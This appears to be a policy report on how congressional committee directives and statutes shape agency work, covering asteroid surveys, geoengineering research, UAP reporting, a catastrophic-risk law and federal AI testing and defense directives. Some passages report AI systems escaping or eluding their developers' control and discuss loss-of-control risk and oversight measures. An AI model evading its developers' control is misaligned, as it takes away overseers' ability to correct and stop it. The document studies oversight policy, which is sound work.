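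Earlier presidents had long objected to committee vetoes, and Bush told agencies to stop treating report earmarks as instructions. But they tolerated the system because fighting it would have lost them flexibility or votes. The Trump administration has been more willing to risk those losses, and Republican majorities in Congress have seldom imposed them.

The other reading is that the break is temporary and agencies will comply again because they need new appropriations every year. The senators' success over NIH, the return of the teacher-training grants, and the Agriculture Department's published list of what it owed Congress all fit this view. Agencies evidently still answer their appropriators on routine matters.

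Yet when the annual budget came around after the first withholdings, appropriators used it mainly to write clearer instructions. A threat they repeatedly decline to carry out will lose its force. The administration has also removed or sidelined many of the agency lawyers and budget officers who used to insist on compliance, so they may not be there to restore the habit. The norm could still recover under a president who wants good relations with the committees, or under a Congress willing to withhold something the President values. For now, the first reading explains more of the evidence, provided it means that compliance depends on the White House's tolerance, not its active help. Committees can still get a briefing or a report on a subject the White House does not care about, but they are much less likely to move money toward one it opposes.

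## Past instructions about rare or unproven dangers

The compliance model predicts that agencies will write about rare catastrophes more readily than they will pay to prepare for them. Several past requests from Congress serve as unintended tests of this prediction. Congress has asked agencies about asteroids, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and unidentified objects in military airspace, each time starting with text that was not law. In 2022 it also passed a binding law on catastrophes that could set back or end civilization, including those that AI might cause. That law provides a comparison because the agencies it covers were legally required to comply.

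### The asteroid survey

After an asteroid passed close to Earth in 1989, a professional society of aerospace engineers recommended studies of how to find such objects faster and how to stop one from hitting the planet, and took these recommendations to the House science committee. The committee adopted them in September 1990 in language accompanying a NASA authorization bill. It conceded that the chance of a large impact was extremely small, but thought it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat" and directed NASA to hold two workshops. One would design a program, with costs and a schedule, for finding asteroids much faster, and the other would look at ways to deflect or destroy them.

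This language begins "The Committee believes", which is how committees write in their reports, although the experts who attended the first workshop later described it as part of the authorization act. The committee asked for studies, only suggested that NASA finish them within about a year, and did not mention money for telescopes.

NASA assembled 24 specialists from four continents, who first met nine months later. Their report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, argues that any attempt to prevent impacts has to begin with a comprehensive search. It proposes a network of ground-based telescopes to look for asteroids more than a kilometer wide, which are large enough to cause worldwide damage. NASA scheduled the workshop on deflection for 1992.

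The committee received the document, but the proposed network was not built. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, recalled that the subject had very little support outside the committee when he presented the proposal there in 1993. After fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, the committee asked NASA for another plan, and a group under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker wrote one. According to a hearing summary reprinted in *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids*, a NASA official later told the committee that the agency was following all of the group's recommendations except building a dedicated two-meter telescope, because upgrades to existing telescopes could do the job.

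In 1998 NASA adopted a target of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer by 2008. *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), a House Committee on Science report on the bill of that name, summarizes a 2002 hearing on the search. The six teams NASA funded had by then found more than 600 of an estimated 1,000 such asteroids and were ahead of schedule. NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had passed 90%, about three years late.

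Smaller asteroids can destroy a city or a region, and members of the committee wanted NASA to look for those too. At the 2002 hearing, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, called a wider search premature. He added that NASA should not take part if the search was done from the ground, because it was mainly an agency for space missions. Representative Dana Rohrabacher introduced a bill to require the search in 2004 and, after it failed to pass, another in 2005. The House Committee on Science's version covered asteroids at least 100 meters wide and authorized $20 million a year for two years. The committee's report added a goal of finding 90% of these asteroids within 15 years.

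Congress enacted a version of the bill that December. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey*, sets the minimum size at 140 meters and includes the 15-year goal, so one committee's view became a statutory target.

Neither the White House nor Congress provided enough money to meet the deadline. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new program, and in 2009 it was spending only about $4 million a year on the search for asteroids. Spending reached about $40 million in 2014, the year after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. In 2016 NASA set up an office for planetary defense. By the deadline at the end of 2020, astronomers had found less than half of the asteroids the law covers. NASA has committed to launching a space telescope designed for the search by mid-2028, more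 than 22 years after the law passed.

NASA therefore came close to meeting a target it had adopted after non-binding requests, and fell far short of one that Congress had written into law. This doesn't mean that report language works better than statute, because the two tasks were very different. Upgraded old telescopes were enough for the first survey, which looked for kilometer-wide asteroids. Asteroids 140 meters wide are much fainter and many times more numerous, so NASA needed new instruments to find them, and the law didn't fund the extra work.

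It is also unclear how much the 1990 language contributed to the first survey. Scientists had proposed in 1980 that an impact killed the dinosaurs, NASA had held its own workshop on the danger in 1981, and a few observers were already finding more near-Earth objects each year. The later workshops were plainly a response to the committee, but the survey came eight years after the 1990 language, and by then astronomers around the world had watched a comet hit Jupiter.

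### Research on reflecting sunlight

Some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere or by brightening clouds over the ocean. Nobody knows what side effects this would have, and a single country could try it without asking the others. According to the American Institute of Physics, one estimate is that the US government spent a total of about $7 million on research into such methods from 2008 to 2018.

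In the explanatory statement for fiscal 2020, appropriators directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to spend $4 million on studying the stratosphere and the balance of energy reaching and leaving the Earth, including proposals to inject material to change the climate. They raised the figure to $9 million the next year. NOAA used the money for modeling and for measurements of the upper atmosphere. A few non-binding sentences thus led one agency to spend more in two years than the whole government had apparently spent in the previous decade, although some of the work would be useful to climate scientists in any case. Congress supplied the funds, as it did for patient safety at AHRQ, so NOAA did not have to take them from its other programs.

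In the explanatory statement for fiscal 2022, the negotiators made a broader request, directing the White House science office to write a research plan, with NOAA's help, for "solar and other rapid climate interventions". They also wanted a group of agencies to set rules on transparency, public engagement and risk for any government-funded research.

The plan appeared on June 30, 2023, about 15 months after the act became law. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Congressionally Mandated Research Plan and an Initial Research Governance Framework* (2023) draws on contributions from ten agencies and a public request for comments. It covers computer modeling, outdoor experiments, ways of detecting whether another country has begun spraying, and the likely effects on people and ecosystems. It mainly recommends comparing the risks of intervening with the risks of letting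 the climate warm.

The title calls the plan "congressionally mandated", although the request appeared only in an explanatory statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also attributed the request to the appropriations act itself. People inside and outside the government seem to have treated the statement as an order without asking whether it was one.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described the plan as "only a response to Congressional directive" and denied any change in policy in its announcement, *Congressionally Mandated Report on Solar Radiation Modification* (2023). The plan mostly describes what a research program "would" do if someone decided to start one, though the Carnegie Endowment read it as a proposal for a comprehensive five-year program. NBC Boston reported that the administration had no plans to start one. On the rules for research, the office offered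 an initial approach that the government "could take" to establish them, which is less than the negotiators had requested.

The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without starting a comprehensive program. Little more than three years have passed since the plan came out, too short a time to judge its long-term effect. So far, the money appropriators gave NOAA has produced research, while their request to the White House produced a carefully worded document that the office responsible did not want mistaken for a commitment.

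### Unidentified objects in the sky

In its *Report to Accompany S. 3905, The Intelligence Authorization Act* (2020), the Senate Intelligence Committee supported a small Navy task force that was already collecting reports of objects military personnel could not identify. But the committee complained that the government had no unified process for analyzing the reports and that senior leaders had given them too little attention.

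The committee directed the Director of National Intelligence to submit a report within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and listed eight things it had to contain. They included analyses of data from the Navy, the FBI and several kinds of intelligence collection, a description of a process for gathering reports from every agency, and the name of an official accountable for that process. The committee also asked whether any of the objects might belong to a foreign adversary, and whether there were signs that an adversary had made a technological breakthrough. It required the report to be unclassified, but the director could add a classified annex.

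Six months later, House and Senate negotiators endorsed the request. Their joint explanatory statement, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), "incorporates by reference" all the direction in both committees' reports and says the executive branch "shall comply". Incorporation by reference can turn a report's figures into law, but only when the incorporating sentence is in a statute. The act itself incorporates a classified schedule of spending, so the negotiators described that schedule as having "the status of law". They could say only that they viewed their other directions as requiring compliance.

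The President signed the act on December 27, 2020. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its assessment 180 days later, on June 25, 2021. The nine-page public version covered 144 reports from government sources. Analysts could explain only one, which they attributed to a deflating balloon. The assessment named the director of the Navy task force as the accountable official, as the committee had asked, but it cited a lack of data on most of the harder questions.

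A month later the same committee unanimously approved its next bill, which required intelligence and defense agencies to hand over their data on such sightings, according to The War Zone's *Senate Intel Committee Strengthens Unidentified Aerial Phenomena Task Force In New Bill*. That December, Congress used the annual defense act to require a permanent office and yearly reports. The Pentagon opened the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office in July 2022. In the first yearly report under the new law, ODNI said the office was also giving policymakers quarterly reports with more detail.

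The office's funding was less certain. In February 2023, a group of senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand and Marco Rubio, who had been the intelligence committee's acting chairman in 2020, asked defense and intelligence leaders in a letter to fund the office fully. In November 2024, more than four years after the original directive, the office was still operating and announced that it had received 757 reports in about a year.

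The committee's 2020 directive was responsible for the assessment, its publication and probably its timing. However, Congress created the office by statute, and the Navy's task force existed before the directive. Newspapers had also been reporting on the subject since 2017. The directive may have helped Congress most, because the assessment gave senators an official admission that the government could not explain 143 of 144 cases, which was a good argument for a law. The first asteroid workshop similarly gave its sponsors a search plan they could keep asking NASA to carry out.

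### A law on global catastrophes

Senator Rob Portman, with Senator Gary Peters, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* in June 2022. The bill would create an interagency committee to assess the gravest risks to humanity. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee would also judge whether the government could keep functioning through each kind of catastrophe, and would write a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would then test the strategy in a national exercise.

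Congress passed a revised version in December 2022 as part of the annual defense act and assigned the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security in coordination with FEMA. It was binding from the start, unlike the directives on asteroids, sunlight and unidentified objects.

The law required a risk assessment by December 23, 2023, and another every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, each must include, among other things, expert estimates of the likelihood and consequences of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. The Secretary must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". That list does not mention AI or loss of control over it, so officials had to decide whether to include AI.

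The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA carried out the assessment with help from the research organization RAND. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) included AI among six hazards. They concluded that AI could worsen other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, destabilize governments and infrastructure, and possibly lead to "human disempowerment". They called the likelihood of such a catastrophe deeply uncertain and found little evidence for estimating it. Their ways to reduce the risk included human oversight of AI decisions in dangerous settings and keeping the ability to modify or roll back a system that goes wrong. But where they set out how to respond to each catastrophe and recover from it, they marked AI "not applicable" because they were too unsure how events would unfold.

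RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, dated October 31, 2024, announced the assessment as new, ten months after the legal deadline. RAND's researchers described their work as informing FEMA's response to the law, so it may not be the report the Secretary owed Congress. Congress instructed that the report estimate likelihood, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. They explain why at some length, and for AI their choice was probably the more honest one.

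Besides the assessment, which was expected to be the easier task, the law requires the Secretary to add a strategy to each of the government's main plans for coordinating agencies in a disaster. The strategy must assume that power, communications, transport, health care and water may all have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the military is too busy to help much. This is closer to actual preparation than anything the other directives required.

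The strategy has no deadline, however. FEMA must hold its exercise within a year after the strategy is in place, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year after the exercise, so neither deadline starts to run without the strategy. The sections that set out this work specify no amount of funding, and the law gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. Nearly four years after enactment, there is no public sign of the strategy or the exercise, though FEMA may have written a restricted version of the strategy.

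It has not helped that Portman, who had decided not to run again, left the Senate 11 days after the act became law. FEMA's role is also in doubt. In September 2026 its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that essentially redefined emergency management, according to *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026).

The binding law has therefore produced roughly what the non-binding requests did, a serious document, and it came later than the assessment ODNI delivered under only a committee directive. This should make legislators cautious about assuming that a statute solves the problem, particularly one that sets no deadline for its hardest requirement. Congress will also have to follow up on the Pentagon's AI steering committee, which is also required by law.

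### What turned documents into programs

A document was written on each of the four subjects. The table lists separately each piece of follow-up work that agencies could have done, because two of the subjects include both a relative success and a relative failure.

| Work | Money | Office in charge | Measurable target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroids over 1 km wide | A few million dollars a year | NASA, through the survey teams it funded | 90% by 2008 | Passed 90% by 2011 |
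| Finding asteroids over 140 m wide | Far too little for the first decade | NASA, with a dedicated office from 2016 | 90% by the end of 2020 | Less than half by the deadline |
| NOAA's research on reflecting sunlight | $4 million, then $9 million a year | NOAA | None | Research took place |
| A national program on reflecting sunlight | None | None | None | A plan only |
| Investigating unidentified objects | Enough to operate, but senators had to press for more | A dedicated Pentagon office from 2022 | None, apart from deadlines for reports | Regular reports |
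| A strategy for surviving catastrophe | No sum in the law's sections on the strategy | Homeland Security, with FEMA | None, and no deadline | No public sign of it |

Funding seems to matter most in whether agencies follow these instructions. Both asteroid surveys had a percentage target and a persistent House committee behind them, but NASA completed only the one it could afford. NOAA needed only a sum of money and a subject to act. This agrees with the statistical evidence from NIH, where committees' requests mainly affected grants that officials could easily direct.

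A measurable target for finding asteroids did not secure the money, but it made the failure to meet the target obvious. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist, count the ones they have found, and tell Congress what percentage remains. Members of Congress who wanted a space telescope could therefore point to the gap year after year. Nobody can yet measure progress this way for a national strategy on catastrophe or for the risk of people losing control of an AI system. A committee can at least ask for something countable, such as the number of exercises held, though agencies may then concentrate on the number.

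An office keeps work on a subject going between hearings because its staff's jobs depend on that work. But an office can last for years without reducing the danger. The Pentagon's office has collected hundreds of reports of unidentified objects, which shows that people are using the reporting system but gives little indication of whether the country is better prepared for a hostile aircraft.

Determined sponsors may explain why some of these instructions succeeded. The House science committee pursued asteroids from 1990 to 2005, through changes of party control, and Rohrabacher reintroduced his bill after the first one died. On unidentified objects, the intelligence committee went from a directive to a bill in about a year, and two senators were still asking for money in 2023. The catastrophe law lost its main author almost immediately. If determined sponsors bring the money, the office and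 the target, those three may be signs of political interest more than separate causes of success, but four subjects are far too few to tell. Sponsors also kept getting new incidents to talk about with asteroids and unidentified objects, but not with supervolcanoes.

Officials told Ginieczki that agencies pay far more attention to appropriators than to the committees that authorize programs. The requests on asteroids and unidentified objects fit this earlier theory poorly, because both came from authorizing committees and the agencies answered both. A weaker version of the theory still fits, since those committees' non-binding text mostly produced documents, while a few sentences from appropriators about the stratosphere got an agency to spend money.

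### The directives nobody remembers

These cases are well known partly because they produced results. People wrote about the asteroid workshop because a survey followed, and about the 2020 directive because the public wanted to read the assessment. A search for examples would find cases like these whether half of all such requests succeeded or only one in fifty, so they can show how a request may lead to a program but not how often that happens.

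Congress has given agencies many other instructions. The House Subcommittee on Space's *NASA reports required by Congress, 1992* (1993) runs to 882 pages and covers one agency in one year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2020 comments on unidentified objects appear alongside at least four other directives with deadlines. The committee told the Pentagon to put someone in charge of coordinating security at domestic bases and to write a strategy within 180 days. It also asked for a plan within 90 days for assessing every agency's defenses against foreign spies, new guidance on sharing secure rooms, and a report on how the military's main AI project would use algorithms that learn without labeled examples. All four had the same legal standing as the request about unidentified objects, and hardly anyone outside the government has heard of them. The agencies may have complied promptly, late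 or not at all.

For the same reason, it is hard to name a directive about a catastrophic risk that clearly produced nothing. Agencies don't announce that they have ignored a directive, and the committee may have received a briefing that left no public record or dropped the request after a phone call. The strategy for surviving a catastrophe comes closest among these cases, but the lack of a public version is only weak evidence that the work wasn't done, and Congress ordered it by statute, not through a non-binding statement.

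Researchers could get a fairer sample by choosing the instructions before they know the results. They could take every instruction with a deadline in a single committee report, ask the committee and the agency what was submitted, and check budgets several years later. The Agriculture Department's published list of what it must submit to Congress would be a good starting point. Until someone does this for rare or unproven dangers, the cases people remember will probably make report language look more effective than it is.

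## The AI record at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department has run a center for testing advanced AI since late 2023, under two presidents with very different views of AI safety. Each time Congress has specified an amount for the center in an explanatory statement, the amount has been the same. If such statements determined the center's work, that work should also have been fairly steady. The department also completed an earlier piece of AI work that Congress requested first in a committee report and then in a statute.

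### The risk framework

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST, the department's standards agency, published it on January 26, 2023. The request dates from July 2020, when the House Appropriations Committee told NIST, in its report on the fiscal 2021 bill, to work on a framework for managing AI's risks. Congress then ordered one by law in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST two years from January 1, 2021. The act passed inside that year's defense authorization, over President Trump's veto.

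When NIST asked the public for advice in July 2021, it cited both the committee report and the act as its instructions from Congress. NIST credited the act in the finished framework. The act is the safer explanation for why NIST wrote the framework, because NIST finished within four weeks of the legal deadline, and the act took effect before NIST could have done much in response to the report. The report may have helped get the framework into the act. NIST was also willing to do the work, since it had already published a plan for AI standards in 2019 in response to an executive order. Nobody can tell whether NIST would have written the framework if it had only had the report.

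Alarm about powerful models does not explain the framework either. NIST had already circulated two drafts when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The act directed NIST to define aspects of trustworthy AI such as safety, security and interpretability (how far people can understand a system's outputs). It did not mention loss of control, but NIST came closer to the subject than Congress had. NIST wrote that safety often depends on being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behavior, and advised that where catastrophic risks are present, developers should stop safely until they can manage them.

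But no company has to follow the framework. In May 2026, more than three years after it appeared, a member of Congress introduced a bill to make federal agencies use it. Legilist's *HR 8819* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the House science committee. The statute that led to the framework also left most of its contents to whoever was in charge of NIST. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

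### An institute the White House wanted

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one then behind ChatGPT. In July, the leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, and two days later Vice President Harris announced that NIST would set up the US AI Safety Institute.

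Congress first provided for the institute the following March, in the explanatory statement for fiscal 2024, which allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. By then the institute already had a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations.

Later in 2024, the institute hired Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, as its head of AI safety. In July it published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then published tests of one model from each company, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Skill at AI development is relevant to loss of control because a system that can do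 AI research could help build its successors with little supervision.

The companies gave this access voluntarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, traces the arrangement to commitments the companies made under Biden to share details of their models with the new division. Those commitments came from the companies' dealings with the executive branch. Congress's $10 million helped pay for staff who could use the access, but it could not have made the companies grant it.

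### A new name and mission

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Kelly left in February. The full-year continuing resolution in March had no explanatory statement, so NIST got no new instruction about the institute.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine AI systems from rival countries. He did not list loss of control. Few people would call that risk demonstrable in the way a working cyberattack is, so staff who wanted to study it would have had to argue that it fell within the center's focus.

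The center nevertheless survived the change of administration, as MeriTalk notes. The testing agreements also continued, and in September 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic described ongoing work with the center on the security of their systems.

The AI Action Plan gave the center much of its new agenda. At a hearing in January 2026, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Representative Jay Obernolte praised the plan for giving the center the job of "developing standards and evaluating frontier AI models" (the most capable ones). The plan also proposed a research program on the interpretability and control of AI systems, led by DARPA with the center's help. Although the administration had just taken the word "safety" out of the center's name, this proposal came closer to a mandate on loss of control than the sums in the explanatory statements did.

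At the end of September 2025 the center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. DeepSeek had surprised the American industry with a strong model that January, and the Action Plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese systems. Lutnick credited the plan for the work. No explanatory statement was in force for that fiscal year, so the center did not need one to take on a new subject and publish on it.

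### Ceilings and floors

The fiscal 2026 act became law on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Under the act's explanatory statement, as quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI, and "up to $10,000,000" through the center.

The instructions say NIST should spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and may give the center "up to" $10 million. NIST could therefore have followed both by spending $55 million on AI elsewhere in the agency and giving the center nothing.

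Congress uses the same kinds of wording in statutes, where it is binding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, would let the International Trade Administration spend "not to exceed $294,300" on official representation abroad, such as receptions. It would require the agency to spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing certain duties against Chinese goods. If that bill passed, officials could legally cancel every reception but could not shift the enforcement money to other work.

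NIST's two AI figures have no such force, because they appear only in the explanatory statement.

The $55 million floor may have done some good, because NIST might otherwise have spent less on AI. The floor is about 6.5% of the roughly $844 million that NIST had left for research and services in 2026 after the listed projects. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, though the Senate Appropriations Committee says the final bill rejected that cut. A NIST official defending the AI budget could have pointed to the floor. But NIST decides what counts as AI work, so it could reach $55 million with projects on manufacturing robots or the accuracy of face recognition, and neither figure includes money reserved for work on loss of control.

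A spending ceiling is much less useful to an advocate. Officials can infer from it that Congress doesn't object to funding the center up to that amount, but that spending more may cause trouble. Yet the center's reported allocation is exactly the ceiling, $10 million a year according to ABC News, or about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Obernolte told FedScoop that the center probably needs close to $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, has supported giving it more.

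One explanation is that NIST read "up to $10 million" as the size Congress intended and has stuck to it. If so, the appropriators did influence spending, perhaps by limiting it as much as by sustaining it. But the match is weak evidence, because an allocation doesn't show what was spent and journalists may be repeating Congress's figure for lack of a better public one. Contracts and payroll records would show what the center actually cost, including any help from staff paid by other parts of NIST.

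### Turnover and silence in 2026

The center had its worst year after the new floor and the renewed ceiling. ABC News reports that the department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was acting director, other staff had left, and the center had stopped publishing its research.

It had also acquired another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the President's preferred term for AI.

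Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more directly involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that about six months before October, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to run the center with him. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

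Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the President could bring the center prominence and money. Both are predictions so far. Either way, the appropriators now have a harder job, because the explanatory statement is addressed to NIST, and NIST's leaders may no longer decide what the center tests or whether anyone sees the results. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists Kratsios as the only witness at the committee's July 2026 hearing on research priorities, including NIST's.

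### The unfinished instructions for 2027

In April 2026 a group of House members wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its Commerce subcommittee. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) cites the $55 million and $10 million and asks for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work, including interpretability and testing. The bill the appropriators approved in May provides $725 million for NIST research overall, excluding members' local projects. The committee's Democrats calculate that this is $119 million less than in 2026.

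The accompanying report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), is dated May 15. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) calls it "replete with guidance" on AI and quotes a passage about the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The committee commends the foundation's spending on AI, asks for more work on training people for jobs in the field, and encourages research on "AI's implications on society". The foundation could fund a study of loss of control under that wording, but it could also fund only studies of other subjects, such as employment and schools.

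The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill and explanatory statement on November 12. The opening pages of the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* list AI among several fields of research meant "to enhance American competitiveness".

The committees' publicity has the same emphasis. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST to help keep the country at the forefront of AI and other technologies. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) puts AI investment under the heading of countering China. Neither summary mentions AI safety, catastrophic risk, loss of control or the testing center. Summaries leave out most of what committees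 tell agencies, so the full texts may still address these subjects. But the summaries show what the majority wanted voters and officials to notice, after a year in which AI systems had repeatedly made news by escaping their makers' control.

No final act for fiscal 2027 had passed by December 7, 2026, so NIST had a House report and a Senate statement but no joint statement. The government was running on a continuing resolution that lasts until December 11 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing a package to keep the government open into early 2027, and that House leaders preferred a separate funding bill.

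### What moved the center

Setting Congress's words beside the other events makes it easier to see what could have caused what.

| Period | Congress's explanatory statements | Executive decisions | The center's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | No provision for the center | Biden signs his order; Harris announces the institute | Starts to organize |
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Biden administration backs the institute | Signs testing agreements; publishes tests and draft guidance |
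| 2025 | No new statement | Trump revokes the order; Lutnick changes the name and mission | Loses its director; keeps its agreements; publishes tests of DeepSeek |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, and at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | Department fires a director; White House officials take a role in management | Stops publishing research |

Congress's statements cannot have prompted the center's creation, because they came months later. They also cannot explain the changes in its work. The center published freely in 2024 and stopped publishing in 2026, though the $10 million ceiling was the same in both years. In between, it produced a major evaluation when no statement was in force. Each change followed a decision by the President or the Commerce Secretary much more closely than it followed a statement by Congress.

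New models mattered too, mainly by changing what the White House wanted. GPT-4 came out seven months before Biden's order, and DeepSeek's success came before the Action Plan's request for tests of Chinese models. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their developers, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will check that they are doing it. Two months later, the government's own testing center still had no permanent director, though such reports might have been expected to revive it.

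Congress's $10 million may have helped the center survive, but the center had stronger protectors in the administration and the AI industry. The best case for congressional influence is that a new administration that disliked the center's name and founders could have closed it but didn't. Appropriators from both parties had recently agreed to fund the center, and closing it would have saved just $10 million and annoyed some of them. But the same administration cut education programs whose funding directions had lapsed in the same way, even though those programs also had defenders in Congress. The administration gave the center new tasks in its Action Plan, which suggests that it saw a use for the center. AI companies also wanted the center to continue, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money.

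Some members of Congress want the center to have a firmer basis than a line in a statement. Roll Call (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to write the center into law, but left its funding for later.

Congress also began asking in August 2026 why the center had stopped publishing its test reports, according to ABC News. The request should have been easy to satisfy, because releasing a finished report takes little work. Three months later, the center had still not resumed publication. The department may have answered privately, or the center may have lacked a director with the authority to release anything. Officials may also have expected more trouble from the White House for publishing the reports than from Congress for withholding them.

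## The AI record in defense and intelligence

Congress's requests to agencies about AI are easiest to count in defense, because the House Armed Services Committee labels its directives and publishes many of them in draft. The fiscal 2027 draft that included the request about shelf-stable blood contains 24 directives. A June 2026 bundle of 65 amendments to the same subcommittee's part of the bill contains many more.

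### Thirteen requests about AI

So many military technologies now involve some AI that the count needs a rule. It includes directives in the draft whose titles name AI. It also includes amendments that request only a report, briefing or assessment, if their one-line descriptions in the House Armed Services Committee's list name AI. It excludes amendments that change the bill's own sections, and one on missile warheads that mentions AI in passing.

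| What the directive is mainly about | Draft | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI more widely or quickly | 4 | 6 |
| Protecting software or AI systems from attack | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping AI under human control | 0 | 0 |
| Something else | 0 | 2 |

A typical adoption directive concerns Project Thunderforge, which uses AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to help plan military operations. The committee asks whether the agents make planning faster and better, and how the Pentagon will extend their use across the force. One amendment calls for a plan to adopt AI assistants for air crews, and another concerns how AI could speed up missile production. The single security item concerns how the Pentagon will check its code as AI makes software flaws easier to find. The two items in the last row concern a proposed AI research institute and ways of gathering employees' views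 on AI systems.

Two of the adoption directives come close to the subject of controlling AI without raising it. In one, the committee asks for a strategy for AI that can operate on its own when communications fail, but does not ask how operators would stop a system they may be unable to reach. In the other, on AI agents, the committee calls it critical to maintain "security and control over the Department's data and workflows". This refers to control over data, and the committee goes on to ask what is slowing the agents' deployment.

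A looser rule would add a few items, such as a directive on competition among suppliers of autonomous software for weapons and an amendment on AI in cyberdefense, neither of which concerns human control. A few of the nine amendments may be bill text, since a statute can also require a report. The bigger limitation is that the count covers only one subcommittee's draft and one bundle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the committee has seven subcommittees and filed its full report on June 15, so directives on human control could appear elsewhere in that report.

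These directives will be poor evidence of congressional influence even if the Pentagon answers every one, because the committee and the Pentagon already want the same thing, as with TVA and the Tellico Dam. The committee says it supports the Pentagon's push for AI agents, and it asks for an update on a project that the department's AI strategy had announced in January. Most of the answers are also not due yet. Of the four in the draft, only a report on using AI in financial audits was due by December 1, 2026.

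In its report on the fiscal 2024 bill, the committee required information on how the Pentagon was managing its use of radio frequencies and what it planned to invest. Three years later, in one of the amendments in the bundle, Representative Lance Gooden complained that the department had not invested enough despite this effort. His remedy was another report, due in February 2027. This example does not concern AI, but a committee that asked for a report on loss of control could easily find itself in the same position.

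### Control in the bill itself

Members who wanted to address control mostly tried to change the bill. The draft's section 1501 would create a program to report and track incidents involving the Pentagon's AI systems. Representative Ro Khanna's amendment, which is bill text rather than report language, would extend the program to any system that "operates in a manner that raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy". It comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything else in the draft or the bundle.

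Khanna's wording is vague enough that if an AI agent ignored an order to stop, an official could log it as an incident or decide that the agent had merely malfunctioned and that nobody was concerned. But the program would at least record incidents that Congress could count, which committees have seldom had when they asked agencies to prepare for rare dangers.

Representative Sara Jacobs offered amendments on people's responsibility for AI. One would require the Pentagon to have procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends the use of force by an autonomous system. Another calls for training to keep troops from trusting AI too much. A third would make the incident program cover failures in how people and machines work together. These amendments deal mainly with human error and accountability, and would help only indirectly with a system working against its operators.

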